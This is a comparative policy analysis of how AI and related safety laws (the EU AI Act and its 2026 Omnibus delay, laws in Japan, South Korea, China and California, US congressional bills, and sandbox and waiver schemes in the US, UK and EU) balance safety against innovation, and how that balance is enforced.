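| China's generative AI measures | Development and security, with equal emphasis | Security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion | Suspension of the service; fines only under other laws | August 2023 |
| EU AI Act | A better internal market and more use of trustworthy AI, with "a high level of protection" and support for innovation | Bans on some uses; risk controls for high-risk systems and the most capable models | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
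| Japan's AI promotion law | Promoting AI research and use | Cooperation with government policy | None | June to September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People's rights and dignity, quality of life, national competitiveness | Risk management for the largest models and for "high-impact" uses | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency about catastrophic risk, alongside continued innovation | Publishing and following a safety framework; reporting serious incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
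| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No purpose clause | Self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Loss of authorisation, fines, and prison for hiding safety information | Passed May 2024; full operation planned for late 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The purpose clause of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 1*, lists the law's aims as improving the internal market, increasing the use of trustworthy AI, "ensuring a high level of protection" for people's health, safety and rights, and "supporting innovation". The wording leans towards protection because "ensuring" is a stronger verb than "supporting", but the clause doesn't rank the two aims.

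The duties depend on the kind of AI. The Act bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It classes two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists systems for sensitive decisions such as hiring, lending and policing, and Annex I covers AI that forms part of a product with its own safety laws, such as a medical device or a lift. Providers of both must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce any "systemic" risks.

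The EU's AI Act names innovation in its purpose clause, but mostly supports it through extra help. The Act gives small companies lower fines and simpler paperwork, and requires every member country to have a regulatory sandbox. As written, its rules on high-risk systems don't direct regulators to accept more danger from a system because it is new or promising. The British Growth Duty, by contrast, applies whenever a regulator uses one of the functions it covers.

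### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

EU lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk rules before they could take effect. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were ready, with a fixed deadline as a backstop, but Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have started.

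| Obligation | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive decisions (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New | 2 December 2026 |

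The Omnibus didn't change the existing bans, which have applied since February 2025, or the timetable for general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). People who worry mainly about the most powerful models therefore lost little from the delay, while job applicants and borrowers lost more.

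Lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and on national authorities that weren't ready, and the evidence supports them. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, which makes compliance cheaper and more certain. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Under the old dates, companies would have had to comply without a standard to follow, which would have been possible but expensive, particularly for small companies.

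The official description of the package as simplification "without reducing the level of protection" is less convincing. A rule protects no one until it applies, and some of the lost protection will outlast the delay. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless the provider significantly changes their design. A company that first sells a CV-screening program in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same version indefinitely, even though under the old dates it would have had to comply from the start. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption matters less for software that changes every few months, because a big enough update ends it, than for products that stay the same for years.

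Other changes also reduce what companies have to do. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI knowledge without having to guarantee any particular level, whereas the old text required a "sufficient" one. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as serving a safety function, though it can still be high-risk if its failure would endanger people. Industrial machinery moved from the main high-risk rules to its own safety law, and the Commission must write matching requirements into that law by August 2028.

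Although the Omnibus has "simplification" in its title, it gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, much stronger powers over systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from industry's side. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only delay its requirements. She is mostly right about the content of the duties, since a hiring system will need the same kind of risk management in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. But starting the rules sixteen months late, after many products have qualified for an exemption, weakens them. Companies may also reasonably suspect that lawmakers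 will postpone the date again.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025 to promote the research, development and use of AI, an aim stated in the law's full name. The law set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025. The government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then issue guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but there is no penalty if they don't. Ministers relied on existing laws on crime, copyright and privacy to deal with actual harm, but nobody has to test an advanced model before releasing it.

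South Korea's law looks much closer to Europe's. Its purpose clause begins with protecting people's rights and dignity and ends with strengthening national competitiveness. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI. High-impact AI includes uses in healthcare, energy and hiring. Developers of the largest models, which the government's decree defines by the computing power used in training, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

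If a company fails to manage the risks of a huge model, South Korea's science ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for a company able to train such a model. The ministry can also order a company to stop, which is a more serious threat. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect, to give businesses time to adapt.

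China's rules give innovation and safety equal weight more explicitly than anyone else's. Article 3 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the internet regulator and six other bodies issued in July 2023, commits the state to placing equal emphasis on development and security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and here it also covers political stability. Companies must keep their services free of content that threatens the state or the Communist Party's "core socialist values", as well as discrimination and false information.

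In China, a company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public, and companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a test before release. But the Chinese test mainly covers forbidden content, so a model could pass and still be useful to hackers.

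The development half of the formula may have had an effect too. The regulator's draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful, and would have allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Under the final version, companies must take "effective measures" to improve the data. It also drops that fine, exempts services that companies don't offer to the Chinese public, and adds passages encouraging innovation. Companies had complained about the draft, and the economy was weak that summer. These pressures probably led to both the new wording about development and the softer duties, so it is hard to tell whether the wording itself had any effect on the duties.

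### California's veto and the law that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, use outside auditors. The state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for repeat violations.

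Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. His veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it could hold back innovation that benefits the public, and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

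Much of this is an argument about safety, and taken at face value it supports a broader bill. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover both. Newsom's later actions make the size argument look secondary. He convened a group of academics, who recommended in June 2025 that the state concentrate on transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which is at least as selective about size as the bill he rejected. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

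The two differ mainly in what a developer must achieve. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a company had been careful enough. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger, and can't punish employees who raise concerns. But it can set its own limits on acceptable risk, so a company that promises little can comply easily. Publication still puts some pressure on developers, because journalists and rivals can compare their promises and the state can punish false statements about risk.

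The legislature's findings in SB 53 cover both protecting the public and keeping California's lead in AI. SB 1047 had the word "innovation" in its title. The two bills' stated purposes are similar, but the governor signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that it would endanger innovation.

### The bills in Congress

The United States still has no federal law setting safety duties for AI developers. Congress has come closer to removing the states' rules than to writing its own, though not very close. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. President Trump has also used executive orders against state AI laws.

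In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower plan, the draft Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, much as in California, and hire a licensed outside organisation to check that the framework is good enough and that they follow it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In exchange, federal law would for three years preempt (override) state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

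The section list of the bipartisan AI draft has no purpose clause. The sponsors gave their aims in press statements, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes them. Obernolte wanted a framework that "promotes innovation", and Trahan wanted one that meets the dangers "without smothering American innovation". In the part of the draft about advanced AI, the only provision on innovation would have Congress's auditors report on federal laws that hinder innovation. That leaves the safety regulator free to concentrate on safety, which is close to what Sachs and colleagues wanted for American drug approval.

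Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the federal draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum, because states could no longer respond to new dangers. This is only partly fair for catastrophic risk, since California's SB 53 doesn't require outside audits and the draft would have demanded more of the largest developers than the state law it displaced. His argument is stronger for the future, because states would lose the ability to go further just as models change fastest. The draft would also have preempted a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft's supporters offered less in return.

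#### The FRONTIER Act

In July the same sponsors, joined by two more members from each party, introduced the part on advanced AI as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that the bill would keep states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model in an emergency.

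This bill has no purpose clause either, but one of its definitions weighs safety against innovation. Outside assessors must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account how likely and how large each is.

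The definition is weaker than an ordinary cost-benefit test, though it sounds like one. For example, a model that brings $500 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because its benefits exceed the expected loss of $100 billion a year. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save $50 billion a year in expected losses, so any normal cost-benefit test would require it. The definition doesn't, because the model already passes without it. It therefore lets developers leave more risk in place when their models are more useful.

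SB 1047's reasonable care standard would have handled this case better. Reasonable care usually depends on whether a precaution is worth its cost, so a developer that skipped a cheap safeguard against a huge loss would probably have violated it. The FRONTIER Act's regulator could still close the gap through the minimum requirements it would set for frameworks and assessments, but assessors would have to estimate how likely a disaster is.

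The bill also restricts who would be covered. The regulator could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If a smaller model proved dangerous, as Newsom feared in 2024, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. But the bill does cover developers with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it would include a rich laboratory that sells very little. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The other covered developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own framework.

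#### The Senate's version, and where the bills stand

The Senate's approach might turn out stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters reporting that in September senators were drafting a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

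Senior Republicans are backing a draft that includes a power to block releases, even though the White House ruled that power out of its voluntary scheme in June. But these terms come from leaks by aides and a lobbyist during negotiations, so they are a poor guide to the final text.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the June draft was only a text for discussion. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass lapses when its term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

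### A safety floor for self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows how a legislature can set a minimum safety standard in advance. A vehicle can drive itself on British roads only if ministers authorise it, and they must judge whether it can travel "safely and legally" against a published statement of safety principles. The Act requires that statement to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with them than without them.

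Cost and growth don't appear in that test. A minister who wanted to help British companies compete could speed up the paperwork or fund trials, but couldn't lawfully publish principles that aimed for vehicles slightly more dangerous than a careful driver. The benchmark is also stricter than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could be safer than average and still fail.

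The safety floor only governs what ministers must aim for when they write the principles, and someone still has to measure whether a given car meets them. A few million miles of test driving can't prove much about deaths, because deaths are rare per mile even among human drivers. Parliament also hasn't defined exactly how safe a careful and competent driver is, so ministers could set a lenient benchmark, though they would have to defend it on safety grounds.

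Parliament could set a minimum safety standard partly because decades of crash records gave it a benchmark, which general-purpose AI models lack. A legislature could fairly easily set a similar standard for narrower systems, for instance by requiring diagnostic software to miss no more tumours than a competent radiologist.

### When a purpose clause affects how duties apply

Courts in all three main jurisdictions use a law's purpose to interpret its wording, within limits. The US Supreme Court set one such limit in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). A law required the veterans' department to reserve contracts for veteran-owned businesses when enough of them could bid, with the stated purpose of meeting the department's yearly goals. The department argued that it could stop because it had met its goals. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the stated purpose couldn't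 limit a clear duty. An AI company would likewise fail if it argued that a fixed reporting deadline shouldn't apply to it because the law also aims to support innovation.

A law's purpose matters much more when the law leaves a choice open. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers asked a minister to send their complaint about milk prices to an investigating committee, and he refused, partly because he might have had to act on its findings. Britain's highest court held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that gave it to him. The judges worked out that policy from the Act as a whole, so a British law can have a binding purpose without a purpose clause, which is one reason the Automated Vehicles Act can do without one.

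The EU's Court of Justice gives purpose the most weight, since it routinely reads a provision in the light of its wording, its context and the aims of the law. The AI Act leaves room for such interpretation. For example, it allows a high-risk system to carry some remaining risk if the provider can judge that risk "acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit. Suppose a company's hiring software still rejects older applicants slightly too often, and the company argues that fixing this would delay the product by a year. A regulator could rely on the aim of "a high level of protection", and the company on "supporting innovation". The regulator has the stronger argument, because the clause refers to "ensuring" protection. But the company would not have its argument if the clause mentioned only protection, and it will probably use it in negotiations long before the case reaches a judge.

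Article 1 puts improving the internal market first among the AI Act's aims partly to protect the Act from legal challenge. The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act rests largely on the power to improve the internal market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive banning most tobacco advertising because it didn't genuinely improve that market. The order of the aims therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking.

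Lawmakers can make a purpose binding by repeating it in the provision that grants a power. The Omnibus lets the Commission lift some AI Act duties for products whose own safety laws already cover the same matters, but only if those laws protect people equally well and the change doesn't reduce "the overall level of protection". Anyone directly affected who thought the Commission had exceeded this power could cite these specific conditions in court, which would be far more useful than a general aim in Article 1.

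Elsewhere the stated aims have much less effect. Japan's law imposes no duty that a company could be punished for breaking, so its aims are of little use in interpreting it. South Korea's ministry could use the aims in the country's law to decide when to order a correction. Chinese officials can use the formula of equal emphasis to justify either leniency or strictness, and companies rarely challenge the internet regulator in court. Obernolte's and Trahan's press statements have no legal force, although an American judge might look at them when interpreting an ambiguous section.

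A purpose clause also can't bind the legislature that wrote it. In 2026, Parliament and the member governments postponed the high-risk rules without changing the aims in Article 1(1).

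## Waivers and sandboxes that suspend safety rules

A waiver lifts a rule for one company, or a small group, for a limited period, whereas EU lawmakers gave every company the same extra time when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Someone therefore has to decide whether a particular product is worth the extra risk, and the details of the waiver scheme largely determine that decision.

Many regulatory sandboxes waive no rules. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation paper from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), describes most British sandboxes as advisory, meaning that the regulator helps companies understand the rules but does not exempt them. The medicines regulator's AI Airlock is one of these, so patients lose no protection. It is being used to work out how the rules on medical devices apply to software that transcribes doctors' consultations, and how developers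 can keep updating such software without a slow review each time.

The four schemes below go further, or could. In all of them the company remains liable for harm it causes.

| | SANDBOX Act (US bill) | Planned UK powers | EU AI Act sandboxes | US vehicle exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency responsible for the rule, then a White House office on appeal | Government chooses the rules to relax, then admits companies | National authorities | The vehicle safety regulator |
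| What the company must show | The product's benefits outweigh the risks | A genuine innovation that meets criteria set for each sandbox | That it meets published criteria | One of four grounds, two of which require equal safety |
| What nobody can waive | Acts of Congress, state laws, consumers' right to sue for actual damages | Proposed "red lines", including safety provisions | The Act's duties, though authorities can hold back fines | The duty to recall dangerous vehicles |
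| If the regulator doesn't answer | After 90 days, the White House office presumes no objection | No deadline announced | Authorities should answer within three months | No exemption |

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Under the bill, companies could request waivers from almost any federal regulation or guidance that gets in the way of an AI product. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) gives examples of what they might request. For instance, the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused credit, because some AI models are hard to explain.

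An application would go through these steps:

1. The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), listing the rules, the benefits, the risks and how it would reduce them.
2. OSTP sends the application to the agency responsible for each rule within 14 days.
3. The agency has 90 days to approve or refuse, and can ask for another 30. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it doesn't object.
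4. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP, which has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns.
5. The company signs an agreement on safeguards, and the waiver lasts two years. OSTP can renew it four times, for ten years in total.

The agency must judge whether the plan's potential benefits, which can include the efficiency of the applicant's own business, outweigh its risks. The larger flaw resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, because the test counts the benefits of the whole product and not just those of waiving the rule. Suppose a diagnostic tool brings $50 million of benefits a year, complying with a safety rule would cost its maker $1 million, and a waiver would cause $5 million of harm to patients. The tool would pass the test even though the waiver does $5 million of harm to save $1 million.

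The bill also defines risk narrowly. A health and safety risk is one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or serious damage to health, so an agency might not be able to count a small chance of a catastrophe. Economic damage means physical harm to a consumer's property, so software that emptied a bank account would count only if it was unfair or deceptive.

Refusing a waiver takes more work than approving one. An agency that refuses must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why it couldn't approve part of the request. To approve, it must list the foreseeable risks and any safeguards, and if it does nothing, it doesn't have to write anything. This strongly encourages short-staffed agencies with many applications to approve them.

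OSTP is also an odd choice to decide appeals. The programme's stated purpose is to encourage AI products, jobs and economic opportunity, with no mention of safety. OSTP could apply for any waiver it thought would advance AI. If an agency refused, Kraus points out, OSTP could rule on its own appeal, and other companies could then apply to use the same waiver. OSTP would also handle renewals without the agency, and would have to grant them unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. The bill's list of decisions that people can challenge in court leaves out OSTP's rulings on appeals, though a judge might agree to review one anyway.

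Companies would still have to report harm within 72 hours and warn consumers on a public website that the product was a test. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so the right to sue might be worth little against a start-up with no money. An injured person might also be unable to argue that the company broke a safety rule, because the rule had been waived.

#### The "Trojan horse" dispute

Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner made the broadest case against the bill in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. They call the bill an unprecedented route to broad federal deregulation, disguised as support for innovation.

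The word "broad" is accurate because the bill covers nearly every federal rule, including those Congress ordered agencies to write, and doesn't limit how many rules one application can cover. Each year OSTP would also send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which both houses could approve by simple majority in a fast-track vote. The list could include rules that OSTP wanted to repeal "for any reason", even if no company had ever tested a product without them. That provision has little to do with experiments and is the best evidence for the Trojan horse charge.

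The claim that the bill is unprecedented is more debatable. Goodwin's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* (2025) opposes the bill just as firmly but argues that it follows the Trump administration's earlier practice of exempting companies one at a time. Goodwin worries that waivers become political favours, since a company whose product depends on a White House waiver has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

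When he introduced the bill a year earlier, Cruz had said in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee that a sandbox "is NOT a free pass" and that people using AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. A company in the sandbox would still be subject to fraud and negligence law and every act of Congress, but it would be exempt from the waived rules, which would still bind its competitors. American statutes often leave the detailed safety requirements to agencies, so a company could comply fully with a statute while being exempt from most of the requirements that made it useful.

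Cruz's better argument is that some rules make no sense for AI. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports sandboxes as a way to find such rules. Kraus accepts that transport rules written for human drivers need to change, but thinks self-driving cars need new standards rather than none. Kraus also thinks the bill does nothing to favour rewriting a rule over scrapping it. Some criticism comes from outside the left. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) calls for an American AI sandbox that is better designed than the bill's and draws on other countries' experience.

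### The planned British powers

The British government wants sandbox powers in its Regulating for Growth Bill, which would also strengthen the Growth Duty. According to its guide for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government identifies a law that blocks innovation and legislates for a sandbox before companies apply. Ministers would therefore choose the rule, with some scrutiny from Parliament, whereas under Cruz's SANDBOX Act a company picks the rule it wants waived. UK supervisors could pause or stop a test if risks emerged, but a waiver under the SANDBOX Act can be revoked only if the company breaches its agreement.

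It isn't clear who would run the AI Growth Lab, the government's proposed AI sandbox. DSIT's 2025 paper offered two models, a single lab run by central government or a lead regulator for each sandbox. The first would make it easier to handle products that span several sectors. The second would leave decisions about suspending a rule to regulators who know why it exists and would have to deal with the consequences.

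DSIT also proposed "red lines" that no sandbox could cross, covering consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Taken literally, these would set a much stronger safety minimum than anything in Cruz's bill. But DSIT's main example seems to cross one of them. British regulations on medical radiation require a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting each scan, so AI can assist but can't report on scans alone. DSIT suggested testing autonomous AI in radiology by modifying those regulations, which exist to protect patients.

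The two positions are consistent only if "safety provisions" means the level of protection rather than the particular rule. That reading would be reasonable, since AI that reads scans as accurately as a radiologist may protect patients just as well. But somebody would then have to judge whether the protection is equal, and a list of red lines isn't enough to decide that. The 2026 guide promises only to maintain "standards and protections" and doesn't mention red lines.

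HM Treasury has suggested using the powers for delivery robots, medical treatments, defence technology and self-piloting ships. If a trial shows that an approach is safe and effective, the government could make the change permanent for everyone. Under DSIT's proposal, ministers would do this by secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less than a bill.

### Europe's sandboxes

The AI Act's sandboxes, in Articles 57 to 59, mostly leave the rules in place but suspend fines. A company agrees on a testing plan with a national authority, which supervises the work before the product goes on sale. The company can't be fined under the Act as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. Afterwards, the company gets a report that it can use to speed up its formal safety assessment.

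Article 59 of the EU AI Act loosens a rule by letting developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose, if the AI system serves a public interest such as health and the data stays in an isolated environment. Developers may not use the data to make decisions about the people concerned.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. If the authority doesn't reply to a testing plan within 30 days, the company can go ahead, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Tests can normally last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and most participants must give informed consent.

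The American bill, the SANDBOX Act, differs greatly on consent. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objects that it "treats Americans as test subjects". Consumers would get a notice on a website, which few people will read before they use a product, and bystanders might never learn about the test.

EU governments are now moving towards real exemptions. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. On 4 December member governments agreed common principles under which a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). A recommendation can't waive a duty in the AI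 Act, but it makes flexibility somewhat easier for national officials to justify politically.

### Vehicles that don't meet safety standards

The United States has had a waiver process for cars for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can temporarily exempt a manufacturer from a safety standard on any of four grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a small manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
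- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- It would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- The standard would keep a vehicle off the market that is at least as safe overall as those that comply.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest, and it has to invite public comments before it decides.

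The second and fourth grounds require equal safety, which makes them far stricter than a test that weighs benefits against risks. A car that was slightly more dangerous but much cheaper would fail them. The first and third allow some loss of safety. In February 2020 NHTSA granted its first exemption for a driverless vehicle, Nuro's small electric delivery robot, on the low-emission ground. The choice probably did little harm, because the robot carried no people and didn't need a windscreen or mirrors for a driver. But it shows how a company can qualify under a looser test unrelated to what is new about its product.

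Capping how many products an exemption covers reduces the damage from a mistake. Nuro's exemption let it make at most 2,500 robots a year for two years. The SANDBOX Act sets no such cap, so unless an agency negotiates one in the written agreement, a company could offer an exempt product to millions of people.

The car exemption process is slow. Nuro waited over a year for its answer. General Motors applied in 2022 for a driverless shuttle without a steering wheel, and had received no decision when it withdrew the application in 2024. In 2025, NHTSA promised to decide within months. An unanswered application is in effect denied under this process but approved under Cruz's bill, and neither default is very good. The first lets a regulator that fears blame block a safe product without giving a reason, and the second can let a dangerous product reach the public because an official was on leave.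 Requiring a named senior official to decide once a deadline passes would avoid both problems.

### What evaluations have found

The FCA opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016, for financial start-ups. According to its 2017 report on the lessons learned, it accepted 50 of the 146 applications to the first two rounds. About 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch, and at least 40% attracted investment during or after their test. Some of these companies would have done well without the sandbox, because the FCA had picked the applicants it found most promising.

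*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2020) examines a fintech sandbox that companies entered in successive rounds, comparing changes in funding at those that had entered with changes at those that had not. Entry raised the capital that companies attracted by about 15%, and their chance of raising any by about 50%. Survival and patenting also improved. The paper attributes these gains partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to investors knowing more about a company that a regulator has vetted. An advisory sandbox could give investors that information without suspending any rules.

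DSIT's estimates are much higher. It cited a 40% faster route to market from the FCA's innovation programme, and expected companies in the AI Growth Lab to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 15%. Selection probably explains much of the difference, since promising companies are more likely both to enter a sandbox and to find investors. DSIT also used the FCA's results as evidence for sandboxes that change legislation. The FCA can relax its own rules for a company, but it can't suspend an act of Parliament, so its results are weak evidence about the new powers.

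Evidence on safety is scarce. The FCA's 2017 report describes precautions, such as limits on the number of customers and plans for closing a test down, but not outcomes. Utah came closer to measuring harm. It launched a sandbox for legal services in 2020, four years after the British one, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The office in charge published counts of complaints and found few that involved harm. That is mildly reassuring, although people who get bad legal advice often don't realise it.

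Small trials would often miss rare harms even if everyone looked for them. Suppose an AI product seriously injures one user in 10,000, and a sandbox tests it on 1,000 people. The chance of seeing at least one injury is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, so about nine in ten such trials would record none. With no injuries among 1,000 users, regulators could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 330. If the government then made the exemption permanent and ten million people used the product, about 1,000 would be seriously injured.

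A trial can measure common errors much more easily than rare harms. If AI misses 5% of tumours and radiologists miss 3%, a few thousand scans with known diagnoses would probably show the difference. Sandboxes are therefore a sensible way to test scan-reading software, but not to find out whether a model might help somebody build a weapon.

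## How ministers, courts and auditors enforce a weighting

Under Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a White House office could overrule an agency that refused a company's request for a waiver. Ministers and presidents already have other ways to make a regulator give innovation more weight, and most don't need a new law. They can write to the regulator, replace the people who run it or sign an order. Companies and campaigners can sue a regulator that ignores its legal duties, and auditors can check what it has done to meet them.

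### Letters to British regulators

On Christmas Eve 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and two of his ministers wrote to 17 British regulators and asked each to propose five reforms that would support growth. Bates Wells reports that in their replies the FCA hinted at taking greater risks, Ofcom stressed consumer protection, and some regulators, including the Environment Agency, said they would need changes in the law.

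The government turned the replies into 60 pledges. The National Audit Office found that about half were new or went further than existing work, while regulators had already announced or introduced the rest. An official who has to find five reforms by a deadline will naturally include some that were already planned. Some pledges involve no trade-off with safety, such as Ofcom's launch of an online map of mobile phone coverage.

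A second letter, on 28 January 2026, was specifically about AI. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026), then the technology and business secretaries, asked each recipient to publish a plan by May 2026 and report on its progress every year. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists the 19 regulators that received the letter, including the Health and Safety Executive, the medicines regulator, the Information Commissioner and the financial regulators. Ofcom isn't on the list, although it regulates the platforms where many people see AI-generated content.

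The ministers suggested four things for the plans:

- guidance on how existing rules apply to AI
- approval processes that can cope with products that change after approval
- ways to make anonymised or synthetic data available to developers
- sandboxes, where regulatory uncertainty is holding AI back

None of these requires a regulator to accept more danger, and the first two could make people safer, since clear rules are easier to follow. Kendall and Kyle also wrote that people will adopt AI only if they are confident it is safe.

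The yearly reports are weighted more heavily towards innovation. Ministers asked regulators to explain, with figures, how they have "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI", and to identify changes that would remove barriers to it. They didn't ask how many people AI had harmed or which rules had proved too weak. A regulator could report this under "lessons learned", but its staff will probably put more effort into the figures ministers requested.

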